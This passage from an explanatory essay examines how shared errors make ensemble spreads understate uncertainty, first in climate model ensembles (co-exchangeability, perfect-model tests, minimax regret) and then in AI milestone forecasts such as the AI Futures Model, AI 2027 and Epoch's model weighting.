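The divisor is the same factor that reduced the value of clustered outcomes in the calibration tests, and it keeps the effective number from exceeding 1/r.

For five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 5/4.2 ≈ 1.19. If each member's error has standard deviation s, the spread has a standard deviation of √0.2 s ≈ 0.45s and the error of the mean has one of √0.84 s ≈ 0.92s, so the spread understates the error by a factor of about two. A threshold one spread standard deviation above the mean is only 0.49 standard deviations of the real error above it, so the probability of exceeding it is 31%, while a normal curve with the width of the spread would give 16%. For a threshold two spread standard deviations above the mean, the correct probability is 16% and the normal curve gives 2.3%.

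| Error correlation r | Effective number of five models | Error of the mean, relative to the spread | Chance of exceeding the mean by one spread SD | By two spread SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.45 | 1.3% | under 0.001% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.73 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.10 | 18% | 3.4% |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 2.05 | 31% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 4.38 | 41% | 32% |

These figures assume normal errors and a spread that we know exactly. With the t distribution for five members, the two probabilities for r = 0.8 rise to 33% and 19%.

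### Why the members can't reveal the correlation

Suppose the five members have a standard deviation of 1 degree. We would expect that spread if each model had an error variance of 1 and the errors were independent, but also if the error variance were 5 and the correlation 0.8, or if they were 20 and 0.95. Adding members improves the estimate of s²(1 − r), where s² is the error variance and r is the correlation between errors, but we can't determine s² and r separately from the members alone.

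Disagreement among models that share errors can be calibrated only against outcomes. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (Jewson and Hawkins, 2018) outlines how climate scientists could make that comparison. Modellers would tune each model on data up to 1980 and run it forward to 2010, then repeat this with data up to 1985, 1990 and so on until 2005. The runs would include four hindcasts from each model at a lead time of fifteen years.

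Four hindcasts are too few to estimate the correlation r precisely. Suppose there were 15 models, and the four errors of the ensemble mean had a root mean square of twice the spread. The best estimate of r would be 0.80, but its 90% interval would run from 0.62 to 0.96, even if the errors were independent and normal and the spread were known exactly. The hindcasts would also overlap in time, so they would provide less information than four independent outcomes. Jewson and Hawkins expect such estimates to be very poor, and consider the correlation effectively impossible to estimate with what is available now.

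### Two readings of a model ensemble

*On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle, 2019) describes two common assumptions about how climate models relate to the real climate. The "truth plus error" assumption is that the models scatter independently around the truth. The "exchangeable" assumption is that the truth is one more draw from the distribution that produced the models.

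The truth-plus-error and exchangeable cases are both special cases of the formulas above. In the first, the errors are uncorrelated, so r = 0. In the second, the models and the truth are independent draws from one distribution with variance σ², so each error xᵢ − y has variance 2σ². Any two errors contain the same y, so their covariance is σ² and their correlation is ½. The variance of the error of the mean is then σ²(1 + 1/m), as derived earlier for exchangeable members.

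If m models scatter around the truth with variance σ², the variance of the error of their mean is σ²/m, and we could learn the future climate to any precision by building more models. Annan and Hargreaves pointed this out in 2010 and instead treated the real climate as one more draw from the same distribution as the models. Under their reading, the uncertainty never falls below the spread of the models, however many there are.

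Sansom and his co-authors find neither reading satisfactory. They call the idea of unlimited precision "unsupportable" because all climate models share some errors. But treating the real climate as just another model ignores the ways every model differs from the Earth. All modellers work from the same limited knowledge and with similar computers, so some processes may be missing from every model.

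One solution follows a proposal by Rougier, Goldstein and House (2013) to treat the real climate as co-exchangeable with the models. The real climate then has the same expected value as a new model, but its variance around that value is κ²σ² instead of the new model's σ². The factor κ (kappa) is at least 1, so the uncertainty about the real climate is at least as large as the uncertainty about what a new model would show.

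The variance of the error of the mean becomes σ²(κ² + 1/m), and the correlation between two models' errors becomes

r = κ²/(1 + κ²).

Setting κ = 1 gives the exchangeable reading, with r = 0.5, and setting κ = 2 gives r = 0.8, as in the five-member example. This table shows the standard deviation of the ensemble mean's error, in units of σ.

| Models | Truth plus error | Exchangeable (κ = 1) | κ = 1.2 | κ = 2 |
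|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 2.05 |
| 13 | 0.28 | 1.04 | 1.23 | 2.02 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 1.01 | 1.21 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |

Going from 13 models to 50 barely changes the last three columns, so the choice of κ matters far more than the number of models. With 13 models, the probability of a value more than 2σ above the mean is 2.7% if κ is 1, 5.2% if it is 1.2 and 16% if it is 2.

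Sansom and colleagues explain that the analyst has to fix κ in advance, because nobody has observed the future climate. Even estimating the past discrepancy between models and reality would take an extremely long series of observations, because the discrepancy changes slowly. Rougier, Goldstein and House suggest a κ of 1.2 for surface temperature, and larger values may suit processes that the models simulate less well.

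### Models with common ancestors

Climate modellers pool their simulations in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Its fifth phase, CMIP5, includes more than 40 models from over 20 centres. Nobody designed this collection as a sample of possible models. Some centres contributed several versions of one model, and some models from different centres share an entire atmosphere or ocean component.

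Even centres that never exchange code tend to make similar mistakes. Huang, Hammerling and colleagues (2020) point out in *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5* that separate groups use similar physical assumptions and computational methods, so we should expect their errors to be correlated.

Near-duplicates are the easier problem, because we can identify them from the models' history or output. Suppose an ensemble has five members, but three are copies of one model, and the three distinct models have independent errors with equal variance s². The plain average gives the copied model a weight of 3/5 and each of the others 1/5. The variance of the average's error is (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04)s² = 0.44s², so it is about as accurate as the mean of 2.3 independent models. Removing two of the copies raises this number to 3. The three closely related weather models in the Pacific Northwest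 ensemble were a milder case of the same problem.

Masson and Knutti (2011) looked for related models by comparing patterns in their output. Sansom and colleagues report that such comparisons identify groups of related models, but sometimes also place models close together that are known to have little in common. They cite Pennell and Reichler (2011), among others, on the extent of the similarity, and consider the models similar enough that analysing only some of them loses an acceptable amount of information.

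Comparisons between models can only show where they resemble one another more than usual. An effective number of models based on the differences between their outputs corrects for duplicates but not for an error that every model shares, because such an error leaves those differences unchanged. The effective number relevant to the accuracy of the mean could therefore be much lower.

Sansom and colleagues used only 13 of the CMIP5 models in a study of Arctic warming. They kept at most one model from each centre and chose models with similar resolution but as few shared components as possible. Rougier, Goldstein and House had instead chosen models similar to one they knew well. Both teams wanted a set in which they had no prior reason to treat any model differently from the others, but choosing models that differ as much as possible should capture more of the uncertainty.

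Huang and colleagues instead kept the related models and estimated the dependence between each pair. For 2070 to 2100, their mean temperature was about 0.8 K (0.8°C) below the simple average of the models for central North America and about 0.5 K above it for East Asia. These shifts are small compared with the 90% intervals, which were 3 to 6 K wide. Their method could not estimate κ, which they set to 1 for lack of information.

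### Weighting models by past performance

Another approach gives more weight to models that reproduce the past climate well. This helps only if those models also do well at projecting a future climate unlike anything in the record. Weigel and colleagues showed in 2010 that weights that don't reflect the models' real skill can make projections less reliable than equal weights would.

The good record of multi-model averages is also weaker evidence than it looks. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, notes that their advantage over the average single model may follow from algebra alone. For squared errors,

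(x̄ − y)² = (1/m) Σ(xᵢ − y)² − (1/m) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the models' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, calculated with divisor m, the number of models. The variance can't be negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the models' average. For the rain forecasts of 4, 7, 9, 12 and 18 mm and an outcome of 11 mm, the average squared error is 23.8, the variance is 22.8, and the squared error of the mean is 1. The identity holds however strongly the models' errors are correlated, so it isn't evidence that the models are independent.

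Past observations may still help through what climate scientists call an emergent constraint, a relationship across models between the past climate they simulate and the change they project. In parts of the Arctic, models that simulate a colder past, with more sea ice, tend to project more warming. If those areas have actually been warmer than the average model simulates, they should warm less than it projects.

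In the Arctic study by Sansom and colleagues, this reasoning lowered projected winter warming by up to 3°C in the far north of Canada. Around the edge of the sea ice, it reduced the standard deviation of the projected warming by 20% to 30%. It can correct even an error that all the models share, but only if the relationship also holds on Earth, and there should be a physical reason to expect that it does.

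The relationship between models' temperature biases and their projected warming also depends on which models are included. North of Alaska, Sansom and colleagues found a much stronger relationship than an earlier study of 22 models because they left out some of those models. Two of these were much too warm in that region and two much too cold, yet all four projected similar warming, which had hidden the relationship among the others.

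### Widening the range by judgement

If shared errors make the spread too narrow, the obvious remedy is to widen it. Jewson and Hawkins assume that m models are equally correlated samples from the distribution of possible future temperatures. Maximum likelihood then gives the variance of that distribution as

σ̂² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (m(1 − r)).

This is the ordinary variance of the models divided by 1 − r to correct for correlation, which reduces the expected spread by that factor.

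They applied the formula to projections of UK temperature from 15 models, using four assumed correlations.

| Assumed correlation | Factor by which the standard deviation grows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 2 |

Jewson and Hawkins say they have no real idea which value is right and that it might even be 0.99, which would make the range ten times wider. They admit that they have only replaced an arbitrary inflation of the spread with an arbitrary correlation. The advantage is that other people can see the assumption and argue about it. (For five models and r = 0.8 their factor is 2.24, not the 2.05 calculated earlier, because they estimate the variance of the whole distribution instead of the error of the mean.)

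They also tried widening only the differences between models, not the natural variability within each model's run, such as a chance warm decade. It is reasonable to assume that this variability is independent between models, so it doesn't need widening. For the same r, the resulting range is narrower than when both are widened.

The assumed correlation can determine whether a forecast is worth using. Jewson and Hawkins applied the same inflation to projections of UK winter rainfall from 14 models. With a correlation of 0.75, their criterion favoured assuming no change over using the mean projected change until about 2025.

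The IPCC also widens model ranges, but by expert judgement. Jewson and Hawkins note that its 2007 report showed projections with more uncertainty than the spread of the models. In its 2013 report, the IPCC kept the range that covers the middle 90% of the models but lowered the probability attached to it, calling the range "likely", a term it uses for a probability of at least 66%. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (Sansom, Cummins and colleagues, 2022) gives one such range as 1.1 to 2.6 K, for warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100 under RCP4.5, a mid-range emissions scenario.

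We can translate this judgement into a value of κ. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.64 standard deviations of the mean and 66% within 0.95, so treating the same range as a 66% interval rather than a 90% interval makes the standard deviation about 1.7 times as large. For a large ensemble, this corresponds to a κ of about 1.7, or an error correlation of about 0.75. The chance of exceeding the top of the range rises from 5% to 17%. These figures are upper limits because "likely" means *at least* 66%, but they still suggest that the IPCC's experts allowed for considerably more shared error than a κ of 1.2 would.

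### Thirteen models and the 2 K threshold

Sansom, Cummins and colleagues used the co-exchangeable approach to estimate the probability that global warming since 1850–1900 will exceed 2 K by 2100 under RCP4.5. They derived this probability from a set of related models and a single historical record.

They represented each climate model by a much simpler energy balance model, which treats the atmosphere and ocean as three stacked boxes that exchange heat. A sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide is a good experiment for fitting such a model because it shows how the temperature responds to a single step. But a simple model fitted only to that experiment forecast the full climate model poorly under RCP4.5, with errors often more than six times its stated standard deviation.

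The researchers therefore added a correction to the heating in the simple model, with one component common to all the climate models and another specific to each. They fitted the simple model to the quadrupling experiment, the historical simulation and the RCP4.5 simulation together.

To avoid counting related models several times, they used 13 CMIP5 models that they judged to be roughly exchangeable. The simple model describes each one with 13 parameters, such as heat capacities and rates of heat transfer. They assumed that the logarithms of these parameters come from a common normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, estimated from the 13 models, and that those for the real world come from a normal distribution with the same mean but covariance κ²Σ.

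This distribution is the starting point for the real world, and 170 years of temperature observations then narrow it. The observations alone contain too little information to fit the simple model, so the researchers consider the climate models essential. In the main analysis κ is 1, which treats the real world as one more climate model.

They projected a mean warming of 2.2 K in 2100, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 2.9 K and a 72% probability of exceeding 2 K. They compared this with an IPCC method that measures each model's warming from its own average over a recent reference period. This reduces the differences between models, but the result depends strongly on the period chosen. The IPCC method gave a mean of 2.6 K, an interval of 1.8 to 3.4 K and an 89% probability of exceeding 2 K. Both methods gave a 99% probability of exceeding 1.5 K.

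The probability of exceeding 2 K also depended on the choice of models. It rose from 72% to 85% when Sansom and colleagues used all 24 CMIP5 models with the necessary data instead of 13. They attribute the rise to repeated models and warn against ignoring dependence. Seven of the eleven added models came from centres already represented among the 13, and some were close variants. The other four came from new centres, and several of the eleven had parameters that imply strong warming. Some of the rise may therefore reflect information that the smaller set lacked.

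The probability changed by 13 percentage points even though the median projected warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100 rose only from 1.5 to 1.6 K. The probability is this sensitive because 2 K lies close to the middle of the distribution. For example, a normal curve with a mean of 2.2 K and a 90% interval 1.2 K wide gives a 71% probability of exceeding 2 K, and raising its mean by 0.1 K gives 79%.

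On the same curve, the correct probability would be 39% if all the models were 0.3 K too warm and 91% if they were all 0.3 K too cool.

Sansom and colleagues were surprised that raising κ from 1 to 1.2 left the median and the 90% interval of late-century warming unchanged to the nearest 0.1 K. This offers limited reassurance, because in their method κ widens only the starting distribution for the simple model's parameters, which the observations then narrow. The part of the heating correction that all the climate models share is applied to the real world without any widening. They also tested no value above 1.2, so we can't infer the effect of a κ of 1.7 or 2 from this result.

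### What a perfect-model test can detect

Sansom and colleagues had no outcomes for 2100 to check their method against, so they used a perfect-model test. They left out each of the 13 models in turn and treated its historical temperatures as observations. They then used these observations and the other 12 models to forecast the excluded model's temperatures for 2020 to 2100.

About 95% of the forecast errors were within two stated standard deviations, as they should be, and the forecasts had almost no average bias. If anything, the intervals were slightly too wide.

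The test is valuable because it can reveal faults in the statistical method. Comparing the simple model with the full climate models had exposed the errors of more than six standard deviations, and the test with the new heating correction showed that this fault was largely gone.

But it can't detect an error common to all the models. If model j stands in for reality, the error of the other models' mean is

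(average of the other dᵢ) − dⱼ.

The shared error c has cancelled, as it did in the spread. The variance of this test error is

(1 − r)s²(1 + 1/(m − 1)),

which is exactly the value that the spread of m − 1 exchangeable members would lead us to expect. A forecaster who treats the real world as one more model will therefore pass the test whatever the shared error is. With five models and r = 0.8, the typical error in the test is 0.50s, but four of the models would have a typical error of 0.92s in a forecast of the real climate.

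The test also has, in effect, only about 13 outcomes. Each excluded model supplies 81 yearly temperatures, but a model that warms too much by 2050 will usually still be too warm in 2080. The 13 outcomes aren't independent either, because each model also helps to forecast the others. Even if they were, an interval that really contained only 75% of outcomes would contain at least 11 of the 13 a third of the time.

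### Reporting a range instead of a probability

The economist Charles Manski argues that researchers should not choose one assumption just to get a single answer. He works on *partial identification*, in which the data and credible assumptions limit a quantity to a range without determining its exact value.

Building more models of the same kind doesn't reveal the correlation between them. Surveys with missing answers have a similar problem. Suppose 10% of people don't respond, and 40% of those who do say yes. If we know nothing about the missing people, the share of the whole population that would say yes is between 36% and 46%. Interviewing more people won't narrow this range if 10% of them still don't respond.

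Manski summarises a 2021 proposal he made with Sanstad and DeCanio. Since nobody can identify a best climate model, they recommend forecasting with several credible models without combining the results into one projection. Policymakers would then allow for the possibility that any of these models is correct.

Reporting the range across models avoids inventing a correlation, but the outcome can fall outside that range. If the outcome is exchangeable with five models, it does so one time in three. If the models' errors are normal with a correlation of 0.8, it does so 58% of the time. Shared errors therefore make the range misleading, unless someone adds models that don't share them.

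The main practical objection is that users must still decide what to do. Manski reports that climate modellers believe policymakers need a single projection for each emissions scenario. He proposes a decision rule called *minimax regret*, which needs no probabilities. A policy's regret under a given model is how much worse it does than the best policy for that model. The rule is to choose the policy whose maximum regret across the models is smallest.

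For example, a town must choose between a low and a high sea wall. Model A projects that the sea will stay below a critical level, and model B projects that it will rise above that level. The costs, in millions of pounds, include any flood damage.

| | Low wall | High wall |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if model A is right | 10 | 30 |
| Cost if model B is right | 70 | 30 |
| Regret if model A is right | 0 | 20 |
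| Regret if model B is right | 40 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 40 | 20 |

Minimax regret favours the high wall. But if model B has probability p of being right, the low wall's expected cost is 10 + 60p million, which is less than the high wall's 30 million whenever p is below one third. If experts put p at 5%, the town would still spend 30 million on the high wall, even though the low wall's expected cost would be 13 million. Someone also has to judge which models are credible enough to include, and without model B the low wall is clearly better.

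A town could also work with a range of probabilities. Suppose the critical level is one spread standard deviation above the mean of five models, and experts agree only that the error correlation is between 0.5 and 0.95. The probability of exceeding that level is then between 18% and 41%. That range doesn't settle the choice if the high wall is worth building only when the probability is above 33%. If the high wall cost 16 million instead of 30, it would be worth building at any probability above 10%, and the town could choose it without knowing the correlation more precisely.

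## What the members of AI milestone forecasts are and what they share

A range of arrival dates for an AI milestone may come from simulations of one model, resampled test results, several models, several people or repeated runs of a language model. Two ranges of the same width may therefore leave out very different sources of uncertainty.

### Simulation draws within one model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when an AI company will have an Automated Coder, a system that could replace its entire coding staff. The modellers extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizons and guess the time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

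A plain extrapolation assumes a constant doubling time, which the modellers doubt. Growth in computing power may slow if companies run short of chips, money or electricity, while AI tools may speed up AI research. Doublings may also get easier at long horizons, because a system that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

The model uses *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The time-horizon trend determines how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The model then simulates how effective compute grows, including the feedback from AI systems that help improve the software, and records the date when effective compute reaches the required level.

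To get a distribution of dates, the modellers give each uncertain parameter a distribution. The computer draws one value for each parameter, runs the model, and repeats this many times. The crossing probability for a given date is the share of runs in which the milestone arrives by that date.

We can do this by hand for the earlier example of a time horizon that must grow from 20 to 80 hours, or two doublings. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time. If we draw doubling times from that distribution and keep each one constant, 90% are below 9 months, so the probability of reaching 80 hours within 18 months is 90%. Counting the five growth rates in the first section gave 60%.

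With 10,000 draws, the sampling error in a probability of 30% is only about half a percentage point. But every draw shares the model's structure and any mistakes in its code.

Lifland and Jurkovic's program contained such a mistake. They meant the speed-up from AI tools to increase gradually as the milestone approached. In their example, where the speed-up rises from 1.1 to 8.5, it should have been 1.87 at the halfway point, but the program's formula gave 3.06. This moved the median arrival date by about nine months. Every draw contained the mistake, so the spread of the draws did not reveal it.

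The width of the distribution also depends heavily on judgement. AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the parameter values and the rest are intuitive guesses. One of the least certain parameters is how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Changing it can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

### Raw output and overall forecasts

A model can produce several "central" dates. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) distinguishes the most likely year, the median of the simulations, and the date the model gives when every parameter is set to its median. Newspapers had compared the most likely year from an old forecast with the median-parameter date from a new one, which exaggerated the change.

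Even in a simple model, the median date across simulations can differ from the date the model gives when every parameter is set to its median. Suppose a milestone requires two independent advances, each with a 50% chance of arriving within 12 months. Setting both arrival times to their medians puts the milestone at 12 months. But the chance that both advances arrive within 12 months is 25%, so the median of the simulations is later.

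The forecasters also adjust their model's output by hand. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His main reasons were unknown faults in the model and a possible shortage of training data, which the model leaves out. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo mostly kept to the model's dates, though he intuitively expected earlier ones.

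Such an adjustment can move a forecast earlier or later. For a later milestone (an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks), Lifland's overall median was about 1.5 years earlier than the model's. He thought the model's projected progress after the Automated Coder was too slow because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

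Like the IPCC's widening of climate model ranges, these adjustments allow for shared errors by judgement.

### Resampled tasks and systems

METR's time-horizon intervals come from a *bootstrap*, which resamples the test results instead of drawing parameters from chosen distributions. The program draws groups of related tasks with replacement, then tasks within each group, then attempts at each task. It fits the success curve to the resampled results, calculates the time horizon from it, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of these time horizons form the interval.

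The resampling draws whole groups of tasks because related tasks tend to be easy or hard for the same system. Treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow, as it would for rainfall at neighbouring weather stations. A forecaster can also resample the AI systems to see how much the growth trend depends on which ones are in the record.

Every resample still uses the same pool of tasks and the same measurements of how long people take. If the test tasks suit AI systems better than real work of the same length does, all the resampled time horizons will be too long. If they were twice as long as they should be, every extrapolated crossing would come one doubling time too early, which is about three months at the recent rate or seven months at the older one.

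METR's interval doesn't include uncertainty about this gap between tests and work, so forecasters have to allow for it separately. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of six months on real tasks, but ten years on an extension of METR's tests. The second horizon is 20 times the first, a difference of 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months if each doubling takes 4.5 months.

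### The two models behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research, is supported by two models of when a *superhuman coder* would arrive. This is a system that does the coding of an AI company's best engineer 30 times faster, and the company can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has research engineers. This milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder, so the forecast dates for the two aren't directly comparable.

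The *time-horizon-extension* model started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. Lifland's central estimate of the required horizon was ten years of work, and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months. If a working year has 2,000 hours, these horizons are about 16.3 and 10 doublings from the starting point. The model allowed each doubling to take the same time as the last, 10% less, or 10% more. The table shows the effect of this choice when the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

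| Length of successive doublings | Months for 10 doublings | Months for 16.3 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Each 10% shorter | 29 | 37 |
| Constant | 45 | 73 |
| Each 10% longer | 72 | 168 |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, even an infinite number of them takes only 45 months. Lifland gave this case a probability of 45%, with 45% for doublings that all take the same time and 10% for doublings that take longer each time. The full model also added time for making the system cheap and fast enough, and moved the dates earlier to account for AI speeding up AI research.

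The *benchmarks-and-gaps* model started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It forecast when AI systems would reach roughly the level of the best human on these tasks, then added the time needed to overcome the remaining differences from real work. These included large codebases, the lack of automatic feedback, and cost. The medians for the separate gaps add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch, a forecasting company that supplied its own estimates. (These are months of progress at the 2024 rate.)

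The model drew the sizes of the gaps with a positive correlation, because an obstacle that makes one gap harder to close may also affect others. Suppose four gaps each have a standard deviation of 6 months. Their total has a standard deviation of 12 months if they are independent, 19 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and 24 if they are perfectly correlated. The choice of correlation, which is also a judgement, therefore affects the tail probabilities a good deal.

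The original forecasts for the superhuman coder were as follows, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | not given |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

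The forecasters combined the models by judgement instead of averaging them with a formula. Lifland's overall median was later than both of his model medians, so it can't be a weighted average of them. The models left out government slowdowns, catastrophes and serious supply disruptions, so the overall forecasts had to allow for these. FutureSearch explains in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027 Not So Fast* that it added about a year mainly because governments might intervene and AI companies might have setbacks or other priorities.

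In May 2025 Lifland revised both models, which moved his medians to 2029 and 2030. The revised models still gave a roughly 25% to 40% probability that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027.

The two models look quite different, but both rely on METR's time-horizon trend. Lifland used it to calculate the largest gap in his version of the second model, the time needed to reach a longer time horizon, which accounts for 18 of the 43 months. METR also developed RE-Bench. If METR's trend misrepresents progress on real work, both models will probably be wrong in the same direction.

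### Three anchors for one model

In August 2026 the developers of the AI Futures Model added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder requires. They were unsure which time horizon corresponded to the milestone, or whether any finite horizon did.

One new anchor is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI tools speed up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the developers extrapolate the excess over 1. In the simplest version, this excess doubles every D months. If the uplift is u today and must reach U, the waiting time is

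D · log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

One developer's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20, which put the required uplift 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months away. But the current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would give 33 months.

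The other new anchor is revenue. The developers relate the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks, and guess how much revenue the leading company would have when the Automated Coder arrives. Revenue doesn't depend on a set of test tasks, but it can change for reasons that have little to do with capability, such as profit margins.

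Each developer then gives the three anchors weights wₖ that add up to 1. The combined crossing probability is

Pr(T ≤ t) = Σ wₖ Prₖ(T ≤ t),

where Prₖ is the probability from anchor k. This is called a mixture.

One developer became somewhat more confident after finding that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date. He had chosen the parameters before calculating the dates, so the agreement is more informative than if he had adjusted the parameters to make the dates match. But he chose the parameters for all three anchors, and the developers acknowledge that they may have subconsciously leaned towards their existing views. The anchors also share the rest of the model, including its assumptions about the growth of computing power and the effect of AI on research. If computing power grows more slowly than assumed, all three dates will be too early.

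Another developer thought the model was too confident. He lowered its probability of the Automated Coder arriving by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

The August forecasts also assume that progress will be as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose such a forecast gives a 40% chance of crossing the threshold by some date, and there is a 25% chance that governments or companies slow development enough to prevent a crossing by then. The probability of crossing by that date is then 0.75 × 40% = 30%. The spread of the simulations does not reflect this reduction.

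METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) concludes that the main results of the AI Futures Model survive considerable simplification. This makes it less likely that those results come from some unnecessary detail. But both models depend on estimates of algorithmic progress, which METR calls highly uncertain, and on how effective compute translates into automation of real tasks, so their agreement doesn't test these inputs.

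### How Epoch weighted published models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, reviewed ten forecasts of transformative or general AI, most from 2022 or earlier. Five came from explicit models and five mainly from judgement. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions were to be essentially correct, and Epoch averaged their weights.

| Model | Basis | Probability by 2050 | Average weight |
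|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | computation needed to match the brain or evolution | 47% | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | years of AI research without success | 11% | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | past changes in the growth of the world economy | 8% | 0.16 |
| Insights | rate of important discoveries | 8% | 0.03 |
| Brain emulation | progress towards simulating a whole brain | 25% | 0.03 |

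Epoch combined the models with the mixture formula. If exactly one model's assumptions are true and wₖ is the probability that they are model k's, the formula follows from the rules of probability. It gave a 27% chance by 2050. (Applying the weights directly to the table gives 29%. Epoch first fitted a smooth curve to each forecast, which changed the values slightly.)

The result depended heavily on the weights. Equal weights would give 20%, and the eight staff members' own weights give between 16% and 41%. The formula also assigns no probability to all five models being wrong.

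For the judgement-based forecasts, Epoch used the weighted geometric mean of the odds:

p/(1 − p) = Π [pₖ/(1 − pₖ)]^wₖ.

Two equally weighted forecasts of 10% and 50% have odds of 1/9 and 1. The geometric mean of those odds is 1/3, so the combined probability is 25%, compared with 30% for the ordinary average. Epoch reasoned that each person had already considered all the evidence, so it was combining their information rather than choosing between incompatible assumptions. Combining their forecasts this way gave 57% by 2050, about twice the probability from the models.

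The ten forecasts also overlap. Ajeya Cotra built the biological anchors model, and Epoch counted her personal forecast, which came from an updated version of that model, among the judgements. Holden Karnofsky's forecast also drew on several of the models. When Epoch's staff weighted the forecasts, they therefore counted some evidence more than once.

### People's medians and their own uncertainty

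As in the economic surveys, disagreement between people does not measure each person's own uncertainty. The judgement-based forecasts in Epoch's review show how much disagreement and individual uncertainty can differ, although some of these forecasts are already group averages and Epoch interpolated some of the figures.

| Forecast | Median | Middle 80% | Probability by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2059 | 2029 to 2148 | 12% |
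| Metaculus | 2039 | 2025 to 2193 | 29% |
| Samotsvety | 2043 | 2024 to 2104 | 28% |
| Cotra | 2040 | 2026 to 2077 | 15% |
| Karnofsky | 2060 | 2024 to 2241 | 24% |

The five medians lie within 21 years of one another, while the narrowest individual 80% interval is 51 years wide. None of the medians is before 2030, so treating each one as an ensemble member would give a 0% chance of arrival by then, but the five stated probabilities average 22%. Asking each panel member for a crossing probability, or for a full distribution, is therefore better than calculating the probability from the spread of their medians.

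Who is on a panel also affects its answers. The AI Impacts survey went to 4,271 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and 738 replied. If people who expect rapid progress are more willing to answer such surveys, the median will be too early however many reply. Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong records, eight of whom contributed. Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, and 314 people had contributed to the question Epoch used by October 2022.

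Metaculus combines its users' forecasts with a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Its users change over time, so a shift in the median may come from new participants instead of new evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts and compares their answers with those of *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Keeping the same panel makes it easier to see whether people have changed their minds, and comparing the two groups can reveal a bias that only one group has. Neither feature removes errors that all the forecasters share.

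The wording of a question can greatly affect all respondents' answers at once. AI Futures Project notes that a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for one definition of general AI and 2116 for another. The answers also depended on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability.

Forecasters also learn from one another. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing. Lifland says his move to 2035 in mid-2024 was at least partly due to spending time with people who expected AI sooner. Learning from colleagues may well improve each forecast, but it leaves the group with fewer independent opinions than members.

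### Repeated runs of a language model

Asking a language model the same question many times also produces an ensemble. The answers vary because the model generates text partly at random and its searches may find different pages. But each run has the same training and usually the same instructions, so a mistaken assumption about the world will tend to affect every answer.

A language model's repeated forecasts can vary little. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a language model for three forecasts based on each of 6,075 responses to a business survey. About 96% of the variance in the forecasts was between survey responses, and only about 4% was between repeated forecasts for the same response.

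*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a test in which averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with a search tool lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142, or by 6.6%. We can estimate the benefit of additional runs from these two scores. If v is the average variance between runs on the same question, the expected score from averaging m independent runs is B + v/m, where B is the score with unlimited runs. Going from one run to ten lowers the expected score by 0.9v. The observed drop was 0.010, so v is about 0.011 and B is about 0.141. Even unlimited runs would lower the single-run score by only about 7%.

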